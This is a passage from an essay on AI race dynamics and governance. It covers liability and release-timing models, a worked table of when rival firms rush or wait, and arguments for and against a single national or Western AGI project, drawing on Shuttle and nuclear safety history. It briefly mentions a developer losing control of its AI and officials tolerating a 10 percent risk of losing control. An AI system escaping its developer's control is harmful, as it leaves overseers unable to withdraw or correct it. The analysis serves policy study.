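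A firm without rivals doesn't automatically release a model at the right time. Choi and colleagues show that its choice matches the best one for society if it pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. Suppose that a safe model earns the firm 1 in each period and gives customers another 1, while an unsafe one causes 20 in harm. The firm gets half the benefit, so it should be liable for half the harm, or 10. If the tests are perfect, it then releases the model immediately only when the chance that the model is unsafe is below 9.1 percent, which is also the best threshold for society. If it has to pay only 5, its threshold rises to 16.7 percent.

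A second firm adds a reason to hurry, because the first to release a safe model keeps more than half the market when the other follows. Suppose each firm's liability is 10 and its model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. A single firm that releases immediately loses 0.1 on average in the first period, so it would wait for the test results. Two firms that share the market also share the loss, so each loses only 0.05. Whether they wait depends on how much they could gain by releasing first. The table uses Choi and colleagues' formulas, with perfect tests, equal weight on both periods and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' risks.

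| Market share the first firm keeps | Gain from going first | What the two firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Both wait, or both release immediately |
| 70% | 0.17 | Both release immediately |

In the middle row, each firm would wait if it were sure the other would, but releases immediately if it expects the other to. Fear of missing out can therefore lead both firms to rush, even though both would earn more by waiting. A race is also more likely if their models are similar, because both models are then more likely to be safe and to compete for the same customers.

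Competition can instead delay releases when the tests are poor. If both models would fail for the same reasons, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release. Both may then hold back a model whose release would have been worthwhile for the two firms combined.

A single owner would avoid both problems, but might still release at the wrong time for the public. Instead of a monopoly, Choi and colleagues suggest better liability rules, smaller advantages for the first firm and, where those aren't enough, direct regulation. They also repeat a warning that if banks and hospitals all rely on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt them at once. The Shuttle created a similar dependence. After the *Challenger* accident, NASA took 32 months to fly again, and the Air Force and the intelligence agencies stopped relying on the Shuttle.

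The model's results apply less well to the worst AI risks, because the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI system and prevent further harm. A developer that had lost control of its AI might be unable to do this.

### Arguments over a single AI project

The main safety argument for a single project is that it would have time to spare for work that no rule requires. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why a race uses up that time. Much safety research assesses how dangerous a model is, which is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to hold back. Racing also leaves less time at each level of capability to learn how to make models safe. But these are arguments for slowing down, and a common rule could provide the same time without merging any companies.

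Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined the idea of merging Western AGI projects into one in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). They accept that a merger would end racing between Western companies, but think it could also intensify the race with China. They tentatively oppose the idea, mainly because it would concentrate power.

In a race with a foreign rival, officials may accept risks they would otherwise reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might tolerate a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The project with *w* = 6 in the example represents this case, and it does no more safety work than a developer in the race. A government is most likely to create a national project when it fears a foreign rival, so the project could have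 a high *w* from the start.

An international project that included the main rivals would have less reason to hurry. Two national projects could instead agree to check each other's research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which such checks slow the race during development but create instability near the end, when one side may try to break away. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which rivals find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities.

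A single project would also have no other developer to compare itself with. Volvo's results showed that other car makers could have built stronger cars, and INPO could tell nuclear executives which plants were doing better than theirs. The European code's requirement to use the best available methods depends partly on one developer inventing a better test than the others. With a single project, regulators would have to judge what was possible without seeing what other developers had achieved. In Choi and colleagues' model, people also learn more from releasing two different technologies than from releasing one, unless the tests are already perfect or both technologies would fail together. A single project could recover some of this learning by funding separate teams with different methods.

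If the government ran the project, it would have to regulate itself, and outside advice may not be enough. After the Apollo fire, Congress created an independent panel to advise NASA on safety. In 1996, the panel reviewed a plan to hand more of the Shuttle's operation to contractors and concluded that it hadn't created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's ability to manage risk. NASA could ignore such advice for years, whereas California took OpenAI to court within months of the attack on Hugging Face.

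Concentrated power is a problem even if no accident happens. Whoever controlled the only frontier AI could use it against political opponents or to stay in office, and no other developer would have a comparable system to resist with. A safety authority like the Navy's wouldn't necessarily help, since its job is to prevent reactor failures, not misuse of the fleet by admirals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model supports a less drastic option, a cautious public project that competes with private developers. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful, and Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Outsiders could still compare developers, and no single organisation would control all frontier AI. But the public project would need protection from politicians who wanted quick results. If they gave it a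 launch date and then cut its budget, its managers would face the same choices as the Shuttle's managers did.
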